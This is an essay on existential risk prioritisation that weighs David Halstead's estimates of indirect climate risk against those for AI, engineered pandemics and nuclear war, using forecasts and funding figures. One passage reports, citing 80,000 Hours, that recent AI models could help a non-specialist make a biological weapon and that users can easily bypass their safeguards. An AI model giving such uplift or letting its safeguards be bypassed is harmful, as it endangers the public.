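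Several papers take this view. *Global systemic risk* (Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues) describes how dangers interact, how local shocks cascade and how slow stresses wear down the world's resilience. *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Beard, Holt and colleagues) sets out a framework that includes climate's indirect and systemic effects. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that sensible risk management has to consider the worst cases, which remain poorly understood for climate change. Futerman also pointed to a 2021 paper by Richards and colleagues on how climate change might lead to collapse.

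Halstead's report doesn't cite this work. *Climate Endgame* came out only weeks before he published, but he had read the two papers from 2021 and thinks his chapter on food refutes most of their conclusions. Readers could have judged that more easily if he had cited the papers.

When Halstead asked for a concrete example of a cascade, Futerman described one in which countries come to depend on expensive and fragile defences against the climate, while farming concentrates in fewer regions. An engineered pandemic kills 1% of the world's population during a major drought, and the global economy collapses. Famine and a massacre by police set off a rebellion that brings down India's government. Its weakened successor comes into conflict with China over the Brahmaputra river, and someone uses a tactical nuclear weapon. Markets crash again, and governments can no longer afford to maintain their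 climate defences. Futerman ended the scenario there, short of a global collapse, and said that thousands of others were possible.

Halstead replied that every effect of climate change is either direct or indirect, so analysing both covers everything. Another critic pointed out that sorting dangers by whether their names have an odd or even number of letters would also cover everything. Halstead answered that even this would work if he assessed the dangers in each group correctly. He is right, but his model of indirect risk covers only one route. In the report, he puts the risk that climate change leads to existential catastrophe through Great Power War at 1 in 100,000. In the summary of *Climate Change & Longtermism*, he gives the same figure for the whole indirect risk, which treats every other route as negligible. When Futerman asked why, Halstead said that war was the most obvious candidate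 and asked what else might be comparable. That is a sensible way to choose what to study first, but it doesn't show that the other routes add up to less than 1 in 100,000.

He also replied that he already covers cascades, since he follows climate damage through failed harvests and civil conflict to war between states. He does follow that chain, but he looks at one link at a time, and shocks can make one another more likely. Suppose two disasters each have a 1% chance in a given year. If they are independent, both will strike in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If the first makes the second ten times as likely, both will strike in the same year about once in 1,000 years. Multiplying average effects would miss this. But each long scenario is improbable. A scenario that needs ten steps, each with a 50% chance, has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and nobody has worked out the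 combined probability of Futerman's thousands of scenarios.

Halstead's best reply is that the same argument would apply to many other problems. By ordinary economic measures, he says, underinvestment in vaccines, bad monetary policy, restrictions on immigration and the mispricing of water do as much damage as climate change or more. If cascading effects from climate change add between 0.01 and 1 percentage point of existential risk, those from each of these problems should too, and the total would make existential catastrophe almost certain. The world was also much poorer in the 1920s and far worse at coping with bad weather, but no storm or drought brought down civilisation.

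Futerman accepts that many other problems add to systemic risk, but replies that today's tightly connected economy is too new for its survival so far to prove much. Even if the chance of a fatal cascade were 5% per century, there would be a 97% chance of seeing none in fifty years, which supports his point. Unlike bad housing policy, climate change also affects every country at once and lasts for thousands of years. But Halstead's argument shows that cascades are a poor reason to single out climate change, because AI and engineered pandemics could start them too.

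Futerman's and Halstead's estimates overlap, despite their long dispute. Futerman guesses that climate change adds between less than 0.01 and 2 percentage points to existential risk, but has little confidence in such estimates. Halstead's best guess of 0.001 points is compatible with the bottom of that range, and his pessimistic estimate of 0.1 points is well inside it. Futerman's main objection is that nobody knows enough to rule out the higher values, and Halstead has not answered it.

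### Rebuilding in a hotter world

Futerman's most specific criticism concerns recovery after a collapse. Halstead agrees that rebuilding would be harder in a hotter climate, but he thinks the difference would be small at plausible levels of warming, since economists estimate that 4°C would cost only about 5% of GDP. Those estimates are for a working modern economy with trade, fertiliser and air conditioning, and the survivors of a collapse might have none of these. His stronger argument is that people already thrive both in Britain, where the average temperature is about 10°C, and in South Asia, where it is closer to 25°C. Another 2.7°C of warming would leave much of the world's land within that range.

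There is also some reason to think that survivors of a catastrophe would avoid extinction. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered a disaster that kills 99.99% of humanity and leaves 800,000 people. She found that the chance of extinction rises above 1 in 5,000 only if the survivors live in clusters that are each very likely to die out. However, they might never rebuild an industrial civilisation, which would also be an existential catastrophe.

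Even a slight effect of warming on recovery from collapse could add more existential risk than the total from the war model. Suppose civilisation has a 5% chance of collapsing this century for reasons unrelated to the climate, and warming lowers the chance of recovery by one percentage point. That adds 1 in 2,000 to existential risk, fifty times Halstead's best guess. Both inputs are hypothetical, but an effect on recovery a tenth as large would still add five times his figure.

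### The limits of confidence

In a 2025 discussion of Halstead's report, one commenter argued that the existential risk from climate change can't be above 1%, because otherwise climate models would show a noticeable chance of extinction. But the commenter wouldn't go below 0.1%, because the models' assumptions may fail in extreme cases and this kind of reasoning can't support more than 99.9% confidence. Another participant thought 99.9% to 99.99% confidence was about right, excluding wars over resources.

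The argument is stronger for war than for the climate itself, because Halstead can't appeal to physical limits on war. Suppose there is a 1% chance that his account of how warming leads to catastrophe is badly wrong, and that the true risk in that case is 1%. This possibility alone adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk, ten times his best guess. The same reasoning can't justify a minimum risk of 0.1% for every danger anyone can think of, because the total would soon become absurd. Halstead makes the same point about cascades. But climate change is not an arbitrary example, since he accepts that it makes conflict more likely and recovery harder.

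When comparing climate change with other dangers, it is therefore safer to use 1 in 1,000 than 1 in 100,000. Halstead says he struggles to get his estimate above 1 in 1,000, and 80,000 Hours suggests roughly that figure as an upper limit in its *Climate change problem profile*.

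## Comparing climate with AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war

Halstead ranks AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war above climate change for four reasons. He thinks they are more likely to cause an existential catastrophe directly, receive far less money and work, and probably have larger indirect effects. He also argues that anyone who fears a war caused by warming can do more to prevent it by improving relations between the countries involved than by cutting emissions.

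Halstead worked out the climate risk in detail, but he says he largely takes the estimates for AI and biological risk as given.

### How likely the other catastrophes are

In *Climate Change & Longtermism*, Halstead cites forecasts from 2022 and earlier. Forecasters on Metaculus expected AI to surpass humans at all relevant tasks by 2042, and a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a date of 2040. A 2017 survey of hundreds of AI researchers implied a 4% chance that AI would cause human extinction this century. Metaculus forecasts implied a 7% chance that synthetic biology would kill more than a tenth of the world's population by 2100, and a 0.7% chance that it would kill more than 95%. They also implied an 8% chance of thermonuclear war by 2070.

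According to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the median Metaculus forecast put human-level AI 50 years away in 2020 and now puts it about five years away. That points to the early 2030s, roughly a decade sooner than the forecast Halstead used, though the two questions may define human-level AI differently. Estimates of the danger from AI have changed less than these timelines. In a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, at just over 5%.

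Halstead's ranking is stronger if AI becomes dangerous sooner, partly because emissions cuts take decades to make much difference to temperatures. If the most dangerous years for AI are in the 2030s, cutting emissions now will do almost nothing to ease a race between the countries building it.

80,000 Hours gives no new probability for engineered pandemics, but it reports that the latest AI models could already help a non-specialist make a biological weapon and that users can fairly easily bypass their safeguards. This also supports Halstead's ranking. It is harder to judge whether recent evidence on nuclear war does. The 2025 clash between India and Pakistan showed that two nuclear powers may fight, but also that they can stop quickly.

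80,000 Hours now puts loss of control of AI, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics nearly level at the top of its list. Climate change is in the next group, along with great power conflict. This ranking agrees with Halstead about AI and pandemics, but it isn't independent support, because Halstead did his research for a book by MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours.

### How large is the gap?

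Halstead did not do the arithmetic in this section. If the risk from AI is 10%, as Ord estimates, cutting it by one hundredth, to 9.9%, removes a risk of 1 in 1,000. That equals Halstead's pessimistic estimate of the entire indirect risk from climate change and is 100 times his best guess.

No donor could remove the whole climate risk. Even America's emissions pledges would prevent at most 0.07°C of the projected 2.7°C of warming. If the indirect risk is proportional to warming, preventing that much would remove a risk of about 1 in 39,000, even on the pessimistic estimate. Lowering the AI risk from 10% to 9.997% would reduce existential risk by about as much.

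Many people think 10% is much too high for the risk from AI. Most of Halstead's indirect climate risk runs through AI and biological weapons, so a lower figure for AI also lowers the climate figure, but proportionally less. In the reconstruction of his pessimistic estimate, AI accounts for 40% of the climate risk, engineered pandemics for 36% and unforeseen technologies for the rest. If the risk from AI is only 1%, the climate figure falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,600, and AI is 16 times as dangerous as climate change instead of 100 times. If AI and engineered pandemics are both 100 times less dangerous than Ord thought, the climate figure falls to about 1 in 4,000. AI is then four times as dangerous as climate change, and the ranking depends mostly on where money achieves more.

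Halstead's case for ranking climate change below the other risks is weakest for nuclear war. Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1%, the same as Halstead's pessimistic figure for climate change. 80,000 Hours also gives about 0.1% as the upper limit for climate change's contribution to other existential risks, but considers extinction from nuclear war or pandemics more than ten times as likely. That implies a risk above 1% for nuclear war, more than ten times Ord's estimate. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate and Halstead's pessimistic figure would need another reason to prioritise nuclear war over climate change.

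### Is climate change still less neglected?

Halstead considers neglectedness decisive on the margin. He asks readers to imagine that only a few hundred people thought climate change important, that philanthropists spent a few million dollars a year on it instead of $10 billion, and that society as a whole spent $1 million instead of $1 trillion. He writes that the other risks are in that position "and then some".

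This was an exaggeration. A commenter on the forum where Halstead announced the report pointed out that governments had spent billions of dollars on biodefence and devoted a lot of money and attention to preventing nuclear proliferation. Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, two funders with priorities close to Halstead's, were spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on catastrophic risks. The commenter still thought the world was investing absurdly little. Halstead agreed to amend the passage, but the online version of *Climate Change & Longtermism* still has the original wording.

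The gap in philanthropy is now much smaller than the one he described. 80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropists spend $6–10 billion a year on climate change and $1 billion on preventing pandemics, and that total spending on AI alignment and control is about $1 billion. Around 2023, the researcher Carl Shulman put spending on AI safety at a few hundred million dollars. Climate giving has grown too. Foundations gave roughly $2 billion in 2020, according to Founders Pledge's *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy*. Philanthropic funding for nuclear security fell to about $30 million a year after the MacArthur Foundation left the field.

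If each doubling of spending on a problem removes the same share of its risk, the value of another dollar is proportional to the size of the risk divided by current spending. The table uses Halstead's pessimistic risk estimate for climate change, Ord's estimates for the other three problems and $8 billion for climate philanthropy.

| Problem | Existential risk | Yearly spending | Value of the next dollar (climate = 1) |
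|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change (indirect) | 0.1% | $8 billion | 1 |
| AI | 10% | $1 billion | 800 |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | $1 billion | 240 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | $30 million | 270 |

With Halstead's best guess for climate change, the other three values would be 100 times larger. If AI and engineered pandemics are 100 times less dangerous than Ord thought, AI's advantage falls to about 32 times and that of engineered pandemics to about 10 times. These ratios are valid only if money is equally good at reducing every risk, and nobody knows whether it is. The figure for nuclear war is especially unreliable because it leaves out government spending.

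The gap between spending on climate change and spending on AI or pandemics is wider when government and private money are included. 80,000 Hours puts all climate finance at about $1.6 trillion a year and spending on worst-case pandemics at probably under $10 billion. But much of the climate money pays for things like solar farms, which investors build partly for profit, and the pandemic figure depends on how biosecurity is defined. On a broad definition, the US government alone spent about $23 billion on it in 2023. Neglectedness still favours Halstead's ranking, but climate change receives only six to ten times as much philanthropic money as AI or pandemics.

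These fields are also short of people. About 1,000 researchers work on AI alignment and control, and only tens work directly on preventing people from using AI to concentrate power. The forum essay *AIxBio looks pretty bad* argues that very few people work on the worst biological risks and suggests that too many have left to work on AI. If so, a biologist choosing between Halstead's top problems may do more good by staying in biology.

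### Indirect effects and better levers

Counting indirect effects only for climate change would bias the comparison. Halstead expects that problems with larger direct risks will generally have larger indirect effects too. If many people could make biological weapons, he argues, governments might repeatedly have to stop trade and travel and closely monitor their citizens. That could do enormous damage to economies and to relations between states, even if nobody caused an extinction-level pandemic.

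The rule isn't reliable, though. 80,000 Hours used similar reasoning when it took a direct climate risk of 1 in 10,000 and guessed that the indirect risk was at most ten times larger. Johannes Ackva, who led climate research at Founders Pledge, objected that we can infer little about the indirect risk from a tiny direct one. He is right. Ice on a road, for example, rarely kills anyone directly but causes many fatal crashes. But Halstead's ranking would be wrong only if the indirect effects of climate change outweighed both the direct and the indirect effects of AI, and Ackva's objection gives no reason to expect that.

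Halstead's fourth reason is that working on relations between the US and China, the US and Russia, India and China, or India and Pakistan seems a better way to prevent Great Power War than working on climate change. His best guess is that climate change accounts for only about 1/1,700 of the existential risk from such wars, so diplomacy that reduced the total risk by 0.1% would reduce it more than ending climate change would. On his pessimistic estimate, climate change accounts for about 6% of the risk, so diplomacy would have to reduce the total by more than 6% to do better than ending climate change. But preventing 0.07°C of warming would remove only about 0.15% of the total risk, even on that estimate.

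It is hard to know whether donors can achieve even that much. They can see whether a clean-energy law passed, but not whether a meeting between retired generals prevented a war. Direct work on the Indus could help sooner than cutting emissions, because the danger of a misunderstanding would fall almost immediately if India resumed sharing river data, while lower emissions would take decades to make the rivers more predictable. But a charity may have no way to persuade India to share the data.

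80,000 Hours makes a more general argument against working on upstream causes. There seem to be few ways for humanity to go extinct, so it thinks working on each one directly makes more sense. By this argument, someone worried that warming will make a pandemic more likely should work on pandemics. The situation is different for a company whose products are all failing for different reasons, because the underlying problem may be its culture, and fixing that may be more efficient than fixing each product.

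Ackva replied that this assumes direct work will succeed. Whether advanced AI is safe might depend entirely on geopolitics in 2035, in which case technical safety research would achieve nothing. This is a strong objection to the general argument, and Halstead himself recommends upstream work when he advises working on relations between major powers. It supports climate work much less, because warming has so little effect on the rivalry between the US and China. Ackva said he had never argued for working on climate change to reduce biological risk, and he allowed that the conclusion might be roughly right even though the reasoning was poor.

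### What if only present generations count?

Halstead claims that his ranking doesn't depend on longtermism. He thinks it highly likely that his daughter will live through a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the arrival of transformative AI, and he considers these dangers serious enough to concern people who care only about present generations.

Shulman compared AI and climate change without counting distant future generations and concluded that they were similar in scale, with AI somewhat ahead. For AI, he used a 2022 survey in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance of an extinction-level catastrophe. For climate change, he used an estimate of 83 million excess deaths by 2100 under a high-emissions baseline, along with the economic damage.

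Multiplying the probabilities by today's population of about 8 billion gives a similar result. A 5% chance of extinction from AI means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1% chance means 80 million. The 2022 forecasts for synthetic biology imply at least 100 million. If a thermonuclear war killed a billion people, an 8% chance of one would imply 80 million. Lower estimates for AI weaken Halstead's ranking more when counting expected deaths, because most climate deaths have nothing to do with AI. If the chance of extinction from AI were 0.1%, climate change would cause about ten times as many expected deaths as AI.

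His ranking then depends mostly on differences in spending. A strict reading of "present generations" also helps his case, since many of the people climate change would kill by 2100 have not been born yet. But his comparison leaves out global poverty, which Shulman also places ahead of climate change. 80,000 Hours cites charities that can save a child's life for about $3,000. Someone who gives no weight to future people might reasonably fund those charities rather than work on any of Halstead's problems.

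Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, and that the case for doing so does not depend on longtermism. They reject one prominent longtermist argument as a guide for democratic governments because it would justify placing extreme burdens on people alive today. Their case supports Halstead's claim that the other risks deserve more attention, but it doesn't show that they should rank above climate change.

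### The best case for longtermist climate work

Longtermist donors may still find climate projects worth funding, even if the average one is a poor choice for them. *Climate Change*, by Longview, an adviser to major philanthropists, accepts that the field as a whole is not neglected relative to Longview's other priorities, but suggests that nuclear energy and carbon capture may deserve more attention. *This Moment in Climate Action* adds that philanthropy can influence how governments divide much larger sums between technologies. Redirecting 0.1% of the world's climate finance would move $1.6 billion, equal to about a fifth of all climate philanthropy.

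Going by the table, such a project would have to be 800 times as effective as average climate philanthropy to match average spending on AI, or 32 times as effective if AI and pandemics are far less dangerous than Ord thought. In global health, the best interventions in one large dataset were about ten times as cost-effective as the average. If climate projects vary by a similar amount, choosing the best ones would not close either gap, though it would come much closer to closing the smaller one. Political leverage might make climate projects vary more, but AI donors can choose the best projects in their field too.

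Climate charities may compare more favorably with global health charities. *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund* uses an estimate that each tonne of carbon dioxide causes 0.000226 deaths, or about one death per 4,400 tonnes. At a hypothetical $1 per tonne prevented, a charity would save a life for about $4,400, not far from the $3,000 that 80,000 Hours gives for the best health charities. However, charities that work through politics can rarely be sure how many tonnes they prevented.

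Longtermists can also fund work that helps with several catastrophes at once. David Denkenberger of ALLFED, which researches how to feed people after a global disaster, says that many of the foods it studies for nuclear winter would also help if climate change ruined harvests in several major farming regions. Donors can therefore fund this research without deciding whether nuclear war or climate change is more likely to cause a famine. One of these foods is seaweed, which people can dry and transport over long distances. ALLFED had not modelled how seaweed would grow in a warmer ocean, but Denkenberger expected that the species would have to move to higher latitudes.

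Careers are less interchangeable than donations. 80,000 Hours thinks an excellent opportunity on a second-tier problem can be better than a mediocre one on a top problem, and that experienced people should usually look for ways to use the skills they have. A hydrologist who knows the Indus and has the trust of officials in India and Pakistan might do more good by working to prevent a nuclear war between the two countries than by retraining to work on AI.
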